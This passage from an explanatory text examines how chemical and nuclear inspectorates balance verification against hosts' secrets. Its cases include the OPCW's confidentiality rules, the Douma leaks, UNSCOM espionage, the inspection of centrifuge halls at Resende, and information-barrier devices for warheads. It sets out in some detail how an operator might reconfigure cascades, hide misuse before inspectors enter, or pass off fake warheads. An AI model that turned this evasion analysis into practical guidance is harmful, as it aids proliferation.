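Every member government also receives some confidential information, in the other members' declarations and in general reports on verification, because each needs assurance that the rest are complying. This makes the system more open among governments, but a declaration can leak from any of the 193 member governments. Inspectors may also include a fact in their preliminary findings even if the host calls it confidential, provided they have consulted the host and still consider the fact relevant to compliance.

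### Penalties and disputes

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The Annex separately forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no time limit. If a government alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate. Current staff face disciplinary action, while former staff can receive a written reprimand, lose financial benefits or be barred from working for the OPCW again. In serious cases, the Director-General can waive a person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

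These penalties may deter a leak, but they do not compensate the victim. Under the Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so the pesticide maker could still bear the loss even if the leaker is punished.

A government in dispute with the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality can turn to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of five regions. The commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with recommendations that neither side has to follow. It can make a binding decision only in a dispute between two States that have both agreed to this. A company cannot start a case itself, so its government must do so.

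Melono (2024) explains in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* that the commission prepares by working through invented disputes. That year, staff from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which provides the commission's registry, helped with the exercise for the first time.

### The IAEA's duties

The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information that they learn through their work. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency may share specific information about safeguards in a State only with the Board of Governors and with staff who need it for their duties. The Additional Protocol adds a "stringent regime", with rules on handling information, employing staff and responding to suspected breaches. The Board must approve and periodically review this regime. The host can keep the most sensitive drawings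 under a form of joint control, in which inspectors can mark them.

INFCIRC/153 has no equivalent of the Confidentiality Commission, but a State can take most unresolved disputes about its agreement to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. This is formally a stronger remedy than the OPCW's non-binding report. However, a leak can be hard to trace, and arbitration cannot undo the disclosure of a secret to a competitor or an enemy.

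### Refusing an inspector

Hosts can also keep out inspectors they do not trust. Both organisations propose inspectors to a State by name, a process called designation, and the State may refuse any of them. A government might object to someone from a hostile country or a former employee of a competitor.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a State has 30 days to refuse a proposed inspector. It can later object to an inspector it has accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the host cannot remove anyone from that team, so a violator cannot wait to see who is coming and then reject the best chemist.

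INFCIRC/153 gives a State 30 days to respond to a proposed inspector, and the Additional Protocol treats three months of silence as acceptance. The State can ask the IAEA to withdraw a designation at any time without giving a reason. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the IAEA's Director General can refer the matter to the Board. The OPCW's Director-General can refer similar refusals to the Executive Council.

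Refusing a few inspectors can remove much of the expertise that inspections need. If a State has accepted 120 inspectors, eight of whom understand centrifuges well, and then rejects six of those eight, the inspectorate loses only 5 per cent of its inspectors for that State but 75 per cent of its centrifuge experts. Replacements may have the right training but will not know what the plant looked like last year.

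In June 2010, Iran barred two IAEA inspectors, accusing them of filing a false report and disclosing information before its official release. In its report to the Board that September, the IAEA stood by its account and expressed confidence in the inspectors. It also said that Iran was hampering inspections by repeatedly objecting to inspectors who knew its facilities. In 2023, Iran withdrew the designations of several other experienced inspectors.

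A host can use its right of refusal to keep out an inspector it suspects of spying, or one it fears will do the job well. Requiring reasons would help only a little, since a dishonest host could always claim to suspect spying. The Board can learn more from a pattern of refusals, because repeatedly rejecting the inspectors who know a country's enrichment plants best is much harder to explain as caution than a single refusal.

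### The Douma documents

In May 2019, a website published an assessment by the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson of two gas cylinders found after the chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Henderson thought that someone had more probably placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from the air. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that he had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected files. It also found that he had shown the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

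A second inspector, Brendan Whelan, kept discussing confidential details of the case with staff after he left the OPCW. The investigators considered both men's breaches serious, but after seven months and 29 interviews they could not establish who had given the document to the website. The OPCW's rules restricted who could see the files but could not stop an authorised person from taking them out of the building.

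The OPCW censured Whelan, and he appealed to the International Labour Organisation's tribunal, which hears staff disputes at many international bodies. The tribunal ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), a blog post critical of his supporters. Whelan (2026) writes that the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction. The case concerned the disciplinary procedure and did not settle what had happened in Douma. A separate OPCW team concluded in 2023 that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had carried out the attack.

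Governments can disclose secrets too. In April 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read publicly from a confidential laboratory report prepared for the OPCW after the Salisbury poisoning. He cited traces of the chemical BZ and suggested that it had poisoned the victims. According to Al-Bab, the OPCW then explained that the BZ came from a control sample added to test the laboratory. That same month, the Dutch authorities caught Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car park next door. Secrecy agreements with inspectors do not protect against disclosure by governments or hacking.

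### Spying through inspections in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors and kept paying them, so these inspectors had two employers.

Iraq moved documents and equipment to hide them from inspectors, and UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi radio traffic to find out how. Scott Ritter, an American who led inspections, describes this in *Endgame* (1999). Some of the units that hid weapons material also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the same intercepts could help a government that wanted to find or overthrow him.

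In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without UNSCOM's knowledge. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had tried to use inspections to learn things outside UNSCOM's mandate, such as Saddam Hussein's whereabouts.

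Some of these claims have stronger evidence than others. People who took part have described the radio interception and the pressure from governments. The account of the hidden equipment relies on unnamed officials and documents about a classified operation. It is less clear how much information from inspections helped the United States and Britain choose targets when they bombed Iraq in December 1998. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM at the time, denied that it had spied for anyone.

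Iraq expelled the American inspectors in November 1997 after accusing them of spying. UNSCOM withdrew most of the others so that Iraq could not dictate the team's nationalities. Its inspectors returned within days, but Iraq never let them back after the bombing in 1998. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade information for it. This reduced the conflict of loyalties, although a spy could still apply to become an inspector.

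### Iran's accusations

Iran has made more serious accusations against the IAEA. After a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at the Natanz enrichment plant, in January 2012, Iranian diplomats suggested his killers had used information from the IAEA. That September, Fereydoon Abbasi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He said explosives had cut power to the Fordow enrichment plant in August and inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next morning. In June 2025, Iranian media said captured Israeli documents showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists.

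The killing of Iranian scientists is well documented, but the claim that the IAEA helped the killers is not. The timing of the visit to Fordow does not show that the inspectors knew about the explosion in advance. An attacker also would not always have needed the IAEA to learn a scientist's name. The Security Council named Abbasi on a public sanctions list in 2007, three years before he survived an assassination attempt. The IAEA has rejected the accusation that it passes confidential information to Iran's enemies.

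Other leaks about Iran's programme are undisputed. The IAEA sends its reports on Iran to member States as restricted documents, and news agencies have often quoted them the same day. Any of the governments that receive the reports could be responsible. The IAEA also openly uses intelligence from member States to decide what to ask Iran. Iran therefore knows that its adversaries supply the agency with information, but cannot tell whether they receive any in return.

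An independent review of the IAEA's access records could test a specific accusation, for example by showing who had opened a scientist's file before an attack, but it could not rule out a conversation that left no record. Iran would also have to say which information it thought had leaked, and doing so might confirm a secret.

### What secrecy costs the public

Hosts have good reason to show inspectors less if they expect their secrets to reach a competitor or an air force. But confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to check the inspectors' conclusions. Al-Bab argues that this left the OPCW open to criticism over its Douma investigation. The organisation expected people to trust experts whose names it did not publish, and activists came up with their own explanations for what it left out. When it published a 34-page interim report instead of a draft of more than 100 pages, critics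 accused it of suppressing evidence, although the final report addressed most of the disputed material.

Much of the secrecy around Douma protected witnesses and outside experts, whereas the pesticide maker's diagram is a trade secret. An organisation can withhold a name or a production method and still publish its calculations, its assumptions and its reasons for rejecting other explanations. The OPCW policy leaves some room for this because it requires the Director-General to consider how publishing general information could strengthen the Convention's credibility.

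The Director-General normally needs a State's written consent to release confidential information about it beyond the OPCW and its member governments, even if that State is under suspicion. OPCW policy forbids a State to withhold consent in order to escape its obligations, but outsiders who have not seen the information cannot judge whether it is doing so.

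## How can inspectors enter a centrifuge hall without learning how the centrifuges work?

The cascade hall, where the centrifuges run, is the hardest room in a nuclear plant to inspect because it contains both the design secrets and the means of making uranium for weapons. In normal operation, each cascade takes in natural uranium and enriches it to perhaps 5 per cent. An operator who wanted weapons-grade uranium could change the pipes so that each cascade's product feeds the next.

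This kind of misuse changes the pipes between the centrifuges, while the most valuable secrets are inside the machines. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues write in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (2009) that the IAEA does not need to check the internal design of the rotors, bearings, scoops (which draw off the gas) or housings. A casing normally hides these parts, so an inspector can in principle follow the pipes without learning how a centrifuge works. But other things in the hall can still reveal secrets. Instrument displays, for example, can show the conditions under which the machines run, so the operator may need to cover those too.

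### Choosing a level of access

In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to agree on how to inspect centrifuge halls. They were Australia, Japan, the United States and the three partners in the enrichment company Urenco: Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part. The participants wanted credible inspections that protected sensitive information and kept the burden on operators low, according to *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984).

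They could have kept inspectors out of the hall and relied on instruments. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), an American contribution to the project, compared several arrangements for radiation detectors at a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio.

| Arrangement | Inspectors' access to the hall | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
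| Inspectors install and service fixed detectors | Repeated | Inspectors may learn about the technology |
| Inspectors install fixed detectors, and plant staff replace sealed parts | Less frequent | No inspectorate had tried it |
| Plant staff install and maintain fixed detectors, which inspectors check remotely | None needed for the detectors | Nobody had tried it |
| Inspectors carry portable detectors | On each visit | Inspectors may learn about the technology |
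| Plant staff carry sealed portable detectors while inspectors wait outside | None | Inspectors must verify where and how staff used them |

The last arrangement would have needed little advance notice, because the host would have had nothing to cover. But it was the most technically difficult, and Gordon and colleagues doubted it was practicable. They considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and purposes, and judged 84 of them practicable. Of the methods they selected, only looking at the equipment could confirm that the hall still matched its declared design. A radiation detector might find highly enriched uranium, but it would not show that someone had prepared the pipes to make it.

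In early 1983, the project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA), in which inspectors enter the hall a few times a year on dates the operator cannot predict. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the participants concluded that LFUA, combined with inspections outside the halls, would meet the IAEA's objectives while minimising the risk of revealing secrets. The same approach was to apply to every technology holder, so no company would have to show inspectors more than its competitors did.

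### A visit to the hall

An LFUA visit begins when inspectors ask to enter the hall, either during an announced inspection or without any warning. The operator must let them in within two hours. According to Durst and colleagues, some countries do not allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays. If inspectors can enter only during a 40-hour working week, the hall is closed to them 76 per cent of the time. That would help an operator who could complete the misuse over a weekend, but not one who had to keep the altered pipes in place for weeks.

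Inside the hall, inspectors may follow a fixed route from which they can see the pipes but not the sensitive equipment. The route must run the full length of the hall so that they can confirm its size. The facility attachment can set out what they may do there. The IAEA's guidance for plant designers, *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), accepts curtains or covers only where restricting access to a location cannot protect the secret adequately.

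Inspectors compare what they see with reference photographs of the hall. The photographs also reveal sensitive details, so the host and the IAEA keep the albums at the plant under a joint seal. The inspectors look for cascades connected in series, undeclared pipes leaving the hall, and unreported equipment for feeding in or withdrawing uranium. The search is easier if the pipes are labelled and run overhead or under removable floor covers. Inspectors may also take swipe samples to look for particles of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's criteria also allow them to take gas samples from the cascades, but operators seldom agree.

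The inspectors can then measure the gas without opening a pipe. The Hexapartite project recommended a "go/no-go" test, which shows only whether the uranium in the product pipe is below 20 per cent enriched. A competitor could learn more about how well the cascade performs from a precise reading. Inspectors need to follow the pipe from the detector back to the cascade, or the operator could offer them a pipe carrying harmless gas. They can use a portable detector or one fixed to the pipe, but by 2019 Urenco's plant at Capenhurst in Britain had removed its fixed monitor and was waiting for a replacement.

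The 20 per cent limit protects information, but a plant that had declared a maximum of 5 per cent could exceed it by a wide margin and still pass the test. Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculates that uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent has already received about 91 per cent of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent. Inspectors would have to detect enrichment above the declared maximum by other means, such as measuring the cylinders of finished product or analysing the swipes.

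### The odds of catching misuse

The Hexapartite participants expected 4 to 12 visits a year to the halls of plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. Separative work measures the effort needed to enrich uranium. By 2006, the IAEA was making 6 to 10 such visits outside its scheduled inspections, according to *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006).

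Suppose an operator misuses the hall for 30 days and the inspectors' visits fall at random through the year. Each visit has a 30/365 chance of falling within the period of misuse. With 12 visits, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 30/365)¹² ≈ 0.64,

or 64 per cent. With four visits, it is 29 per cent. These figures assume that an inspector who enters during the misuse always recognises it. If the operator can hide the evidence half the time during the two hours before entry, each visit is only half as likely to succeed. The table also includes a shorter period of misuse.

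| Length of misuse | Operator hides the evidence | Chance of detection with 4 visits | Chance of detection with 12 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Never | 29% | 64% |
| 30 days | Half the time | 15% | 40% |
| 10 days | Never | 11% | 28% |
| 10 days | Half the time | 5% | 15% |

Extra visits achieve nothing if the operator can always hide the evidence in two hours. Whether it can do so depends on what it has changed. Staff might disconnect a cylinder and take it away quickly, but restoring dozens of pipes to match the photographs would be much harder. Boyer and colleagues suggest that as soon as the IAEA announces an inspection, it could switch on cameras where uranium enters and leaves the cascades. The cameras would record any attempt to remove cylinders before the inspectors arrived.

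Even a perfect inspection of the pipes would miss undeclared uranium that an operator feeds through unaltered cascades and enriches to the normal level. The Hexapartite project did not address this kind of misuse, which could supply a secret plant with uranium for further enrichment.

To detect this, Boyer and colleagues propose that operators record details of every connected cylinder in an electronic "mailbox", a secure computer that prevents them from changing the entries later. Inspectors arriving at random would check the entries against the cylinders. In one example, a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work secretly uses a fifth of it to enrich undeclared uranium. The plant would need 19 days to make one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium, and the IAEA would need 13 random inspections a year for about an even chance of detecting this. By 2009, Durst and colleagues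 reported only three to six short-notice random inspections a year at plants that had them.

### When a plant can make a bomb's worth in days

The IAEA aims to detect the production of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. Large commercial plants could make far more than that in a month. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) studies a hypothetical plant with eight units of ten cascades each. Its capacity is 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors.

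In their scenario, the operator changes the pipes in only one unit. The other seven continue to enrich natural uranium to about 5 per cent and supply it to the altered unit. Nine of that unit's cascades, working in parallel, enrich it to 33.6 per cent, and the tenth enriches it further to 94 per cent. The cascades are not shaped for this task, so they waste some uranium and capacity, but the operator saves time by leaving each one intact.

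After the changeover, the plant could produce 12 significant quantities a month as long as it had natural uranium to feed in. If it also used ten days' stored production of 5 per cent uranium, it could produce 17 in a month. Altering all eight units and using a month's stored production would yield 13 in three days. These times exclude changing the pipes and waiting for the gas flows to settle, but Goldston and colleagues think the operator could perhaps finish both and produce the first significant quantity within days. Inspectors could meet the IAEA's one-month goal and still discover the misuse only after the operator had enough material for several bombs.

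Goldston and colleagues stress that the figures are a guide to the scale of the problem, not a prediction for any particular plant. In a later article, *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (2017), Walker and Goldston use a more detailed simulation and also conclude that detecting misuse in time is a challenge at large modern plants. They recommend adding instruments that work without an inspector present, chosen to suit the plant and the State's possible routes to a weapon.

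### Monitoring between visits

The most developed of these instruments is the online enrichment monitor. It sits on the outside of a pipe that serves a whole unit, so it does not reveal the performance of individual cascades. A detector measures gamma rays from uranium-235, while temperature and pressure sensors show how much gas is in the pipe. Together, these readings give the enrichment. The imaginary plant would need 24 monitors, one for each feed, product and waste pipe in its eight units. The IAEA had begun installing such monitors by 2016, including in Iran, where it later lost access to the enrichment plants.

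Load cells, which weigh the cylinders as they empty and fill, add a second check. If an operator stops a unit from producing fuel by diverting its gas into new pipes, the weights stop changing as expected, so inspectors can tell that something is wrong without measuring the weapons-grade uranium. But the load cells belong to the operator, who might falsify their data, so Goldston and colleagues want the IAEA to have its own sealed flow meters. A third instrument, still in development in 2016, would check the contents of cylinders arriving at or leaving the plant.

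An operator could still defeat all three by telling the IAEA that a unit was closed for maintenance and then changing the pipes, because the readings would match what the IAEA expected. Goldston and colleagues suggest ways to detect the work itself. Cutting into a pipe releases uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, which reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride. Laser detectors could detect the hydrogen fluoride from a distance. Camera systems could also check the pipes against their approved layout and alert the IAEA to changes without sending it the pictures.

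Continuous monitoring creates a new risk for the host, since a detailed stream of measurements could reveal more about its machines than an occasional visit. Goldston and colleagues propose that each instrument send only two bits of information every six hours. One bit would show whether the instrument was working, and the other whether the plant appeared normal or needed a human check. Each instrument would send eight bits a day, far too few to describe how a centrifuge works.

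With so little information, the IAEA could not tell a false alarm from a real one without asking more questions or visiting. The 24 enrichment monitors would send about 35,000 reports a year. If one report in 1,000 were a false alarm, the IAEA would have to investigate about 35 a year, several times the number of hall visits it made in 2006. Frequent false alarms would also make it easier for an operator to dismiss a real one. Walker and Goldston therefore consider very low false alarm rates essential.

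Operators may accept the instruments if doing so also saves money, for example by allowing cylinders to leave the plant without waiting for an inspector. But better instruments alone may not be enough. In *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?*, Goldston (2025) calls it very difficult to verify that enrichment is exclusively peaceful, and suggests that plants everywhere may need modified versions of the limits and inspections in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

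### The panels at Resende

Brazil tested how much a host could hide from inspectors at the enrichment plant it built at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. In early 2004, IAEA inspectors found parts of the site and its equipment concealed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. Brazil had put the centrifuges behind panels and said it did not have to disclose every detail of its process.

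The Brazilian navy had designed the centrifuges. Brazilian officials told TerraDaily that magnets held both ends of the rotor without physical contact, which they believed no other country had achieved. They denied refusing access, pointing out that inspectors had accepted the same panels at Brazil's pilot plant. Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test* (2005) that Brazil also feared two hours' notice would not give it enough time to cover the machines. Permanent panels would solve that problem but would also hide the same things from inspectors on every visit.

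The IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges to make sure that nobody was diverting uranium. It was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), and any concession to Brazil could have encouraged other hosts to ask for the same. The risk was greater because the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had just admitted supplying centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

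Some critics did not believe Brazil's explanation. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that Brazil was more likely to be hiding where its design came from. In 1996, Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, whom Germany wanted to prosecute for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq. Schaab had worked for a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco, and the Wisconsin Project cited evidence that he had also helped Brazil. The panels would have hidden a copied bearing as effectively as an original one, so their presence did not show which explanation was right. The IAEA's main question was what the plant did with its uranium, and neither explanation would have answered it.

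On 19 October, Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves while other components stayed behind panels. A month later, the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle that would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets, as the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports. According to Squassoni and Fite, the apparent terms let Brazil hide the bearings in the first module, a group of four cascades, but required it to redesign the casings for later modules. The terms also gave the IAEA extra surveillance where uranium entered and left the cascades.

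The settlement gave the IAEA the view it most needed to detect rearranged cascades, but did less to help it determine how much uranium the plant could enrich. Critics of the Hexapartite approach had pointed out that the IAEA does not verify the capacity of individual centrifuges, so an operator can understate it and use the undeclared capacity to enrich undeclared uranium. Panels make it even harder to estimate capacity independently. The extra surveillance partly compensates, because even an unusually powerful centrifuge needs uranium, and an operator using the normal connections would have to bring it past the cameras or seals.

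Brazil began testing the plant with uranium in February 2005. It formally opened the plant in May 2006, according to Morrison in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

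## How can a device confirm a warhead without showing its design?

A centrifuge's casing hides its secret parts while leaving the pipes in view, but a nuclear warhead has no such division. A State that promised to dismantle 500 warheads could keep the real ones and hand over 500 sealed containers of something else. To rule that out, inspectors have to measure what is inside the containers, which is what the host most needs to hide.

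### What radiation gives away

Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays, and each isotope emits them at its own energies. A detector can record the spectrum of these rays, which physicists can use to identify the isotopes and work out their proportions. Plutonium also emits neutrons, which help show how much of it there is. This radiation is good evidence because it is hard to imitate without using the same materials. But a weapon's outer layers absorb some of the radiation, so a detailed measurement can also contain clues to the weapon's size, shape and construction.

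A leak could disclose, for example, how designers made a warhead small or how much explosive power they got from its mass, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026). These details could help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon. Giving inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons unrestricted access to a warhead would also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) explains.

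No arms treaty has yet used radiation measurements to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead. Yan and Glaser write in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that American-Russian treaties counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carried them. These counts left out warheads in storage and short-range weapons. Inspectors did use their own radiation detectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the later START treaty, but for narrower tasks. Kowitt and colleagues write that no State has even attempted to confirm that warheads were dismantled under an agreement with another State.

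### From the detector to the light

An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that allows a full measurement of a secret object but shows inspectors only an agreed answer. One detailed design came from the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in 1996. Its purpose was to let the IAEA verify plutonium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes, even if it still had a secret shape. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the measurement system, known as AVNG.

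To start a measurement, the operator puts a sealed container into a shielded enclosure and presses a switch. A germanium detector records the gamma-ray spectrum while a second instrument counts neutrons. Computers in a shielded cabinet use the spectrum to calculate the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The neutron count mainly reflects the amount of plutonium-240, so the computers need both results to find the total mass. For example, if the neutron count indicates 120 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06, the container holds 2,000 grams of plutonium-239 (120 ÷ 0.06) and about 2.1 kilograms of plutonium in total.

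The computers then check three attributes:

- plutonium is present
- the ratio is below 0.1, as it is in plutonium made for weapons
- the mass exceeds an agreed threshold, which was 2 kilograms in the version that Russia built

The imaginary container passes all three tests. A one-way link sends three yes-or-no answers to the display, which could show each as a green or red light. Inspectors learn that the container holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, but not whether it holds 2.1 kilograms or 6.

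The computers have no hard drives and hold the secret figures only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. A separate "watchdog" circuit cuts the power if anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement.

The system also has an open mode for plutonium that is not secret, in which inspectors can see the raw data and check that the answers are right. The measuring equipment receives no signal indicating which mode is on, so it should work identically in both. But the American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers could see no diagnostic information, and the causes took a long time to find. If such a machine had shown a red light, an inspector could not have known whether the machine was faulty or the warhead was fake.

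### How far the Trilateral Initiative got

American experts demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, in June 1999. In August 2000, they showed Russian officials a second one, which tested six attributes, including the plutonium's age and symmetry. The Americans first measured two ordinary plutonium samples in open mode, then a real weapon component in secure mode. The Russians then chose one of the ordinary samples for the Americans to measure again in secure mode, which let them check that the lights still gave the right answer. This was good evidence that the machine worked on the samples, but the Russians had no independent way to check its answer for the weapon component.

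The three parties also negotiated a model legal agreement between 1999 and 2001, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). Elections then brought new leaders to power in both countries. Thomas Shea, a nuclear consultant, writes that the new governments chose to stop the work and declare it a success. The initiative ended in 2002 without carrying out any inspections.

Russian and American scientists finished the AVNG anyway. In June 2009, they tested both modes at Sarov, Russia, on plutonium samples weighing several kilograms. By then the system was no longer needed for its original purpose. Yan and Glaser report that Russia had decided its new store at Mayak would accept weapons plutonium only after conversion into a form that was no longer secret. This removed the need for an information barrier, but it also prevented inspectors from verifying whether the plutonium had come from warheads.

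### Could a simpler object pass?

A 2.1-kilogram lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass the AVNG's three tests even if it had never been part of a bomb. This weakness was tolerable for the Trilateral Initiative because the aim was to put weapons plutonium under IAEA supervision, and supervising a lump would serve that aim as well as supervising a warhead's core. The same weakness would be a serious flaw in a treaty that counted warheads.

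The lower the mass threshold, the more fake warheads a cheat could make from the same plutonium. The United States has disclosed that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least 500 grams, and that 4 kilograms is hypothetically enough for a nuclear explosive. The system it showed the Russians in 2000 used 500 grams as its threshold. If inspectors tested only the plutonium's mass and type, a cheat could divide 4 kilograms into seven pieces of about 570 grams, present each as a warhead, and secretly keep six real ones.

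A higher threshold would make cheating this way more expensive but would reveal more to inspectors about how much plutonium a warhead contains. Extra tests, such as checking that each piece is symmetrical and made of metal, would also make cheating harder. But attributes that describe real warheads closely enough to exclude fakes may themselves be secret, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out.

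Weapons that rely on uranium are harder to check. The weapon's other materials easily absorb the low-energy gamma rays from uranium-235, so too few may reach the detector. Some systems therefore send neutrons into the object and measure the radiation that comes out.

### Matching a trusted warhead

A template system measures an item that inspectors already accept as genuine and compares later items with it. The test is whether the two measurements match, so nobody has to agree on how much plutonium a warhead contains. A lump of plutonium that passes an attribute test would normally fail this comparison, because its radiation would differ from the warhead's.

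The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), developed by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, shows how this works. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) explains that the device reduces a gamma-ray spectrum to 17 broad energy bands and stores the result as the template. For each later item, it divides the difference from the template in each band by the expected uncertainty, squares the result and, in effect, averages across the bands to get a score. A score below 4 counts as a match. An item that differed in every band by 1.5 times the uncertainty would score 2.25 and pass, while one that differed by 2.5 times would score 6.25 and fail.

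Genuine warheads of the same type are not identical, so the system has to allow for some variation. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) lists a tolerance of about 1 per cent for most bands dominated by uranium or plutonium, and 20 per cent for a band that reflects americium, which varies from one batch of plutonium to another.

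Unlike attribute systems, template systems require the two sides to keep a secret record, the template, for years. The host fears that inspectors will copy it, and the inspectors fear that the host will replace it. TRIS protects the template with a digital signature, using a key that it generates from two random numbers, one from each side. Neither side can work out the key from its own number, and the key disappears when the power goes off. If the host later changed the template, the signature check would fail.

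A signature cannot show that the first warhead was real. If it was a fake, matching fakes would pass and real warheads would fail. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes taking the first warhead from a randomly chosen deployed missile during a surprise visit, because a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence needs real warheads on them. If the country put fakes on one missile in ten, the inspectors would have only a 10 per cent chance of picking one, and the country would have disarmed a tenth of its missiles. This argument does not apply to warhead types that the country has already withdrawn from service, which it would probably dismantle first.

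American laboratories have more practical experience with templates than with attributes. Since 1994, staff at Pantex, the Texas plant that dismantles US warheads, have used a Sandia system to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in their containers. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) reports that three template systems demonstrated at Pantex could clearly distinguish different types of weapon, but that telling apart two weapons of the same type was very difficult. Inspectors would therefore still need seals to be sure that a container held the same warhead as on their last visit. In a blind test, another American system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components. Sorting genuine American items is easier than catching a fake built to deceive the machine.

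Yan and Glaser describe a broad consensus that templates suit a treaty covering many warheads of the same type, while attributes suit a mix of types with similar features. Inspectors could also combine the two methods, for example by using an attribute test on the first warhead to gain some assurance that its template came from a real weapon.

### Britain and Norway build one together

The American systems came from laboratories whose staff already knew how nuclear weapons work. In 2007, Britain and Norway began jointly designing an information barrier, although Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain could not tell Norway anything about the design of British ones. The two countries swapped roles for the managed-access exercises in Norway, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts. They built a mock bomb for the exercises, called Odin, with radioactive cobalt and sodium in place of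 plutonium. The June 2009 exercise included the first field test of two barrier prototypes, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010).

The finished device checks only whether a sample contains plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 in a ratio above an agreed threshold. In autumn 2012, the partners tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams, then changed it to make the results more accurate. They tested the improved version in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. These tests let them estimate how often the device would give a wrong result in a laboratory. It remained unclear how to interpret a result for an unknown object in a weapons plant, and the two governments call the device a research tool.

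An information barrier that reliably identifies plutonium is of little use if the host can hide a second source of plutonium under the floor. In an exercise in December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, to plan how they would use seals and a radiation detector there. Their British hosts had orders to put security first and to respond to requests instead of volunteering help. The hosts withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors could not judge whether seals would work on the containers or whether the host could fool the detector, so they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

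A separate British-American exercise in 2010 and 2011 also ran into confusion and friction between hosts and monitors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

### Who handles the device last?

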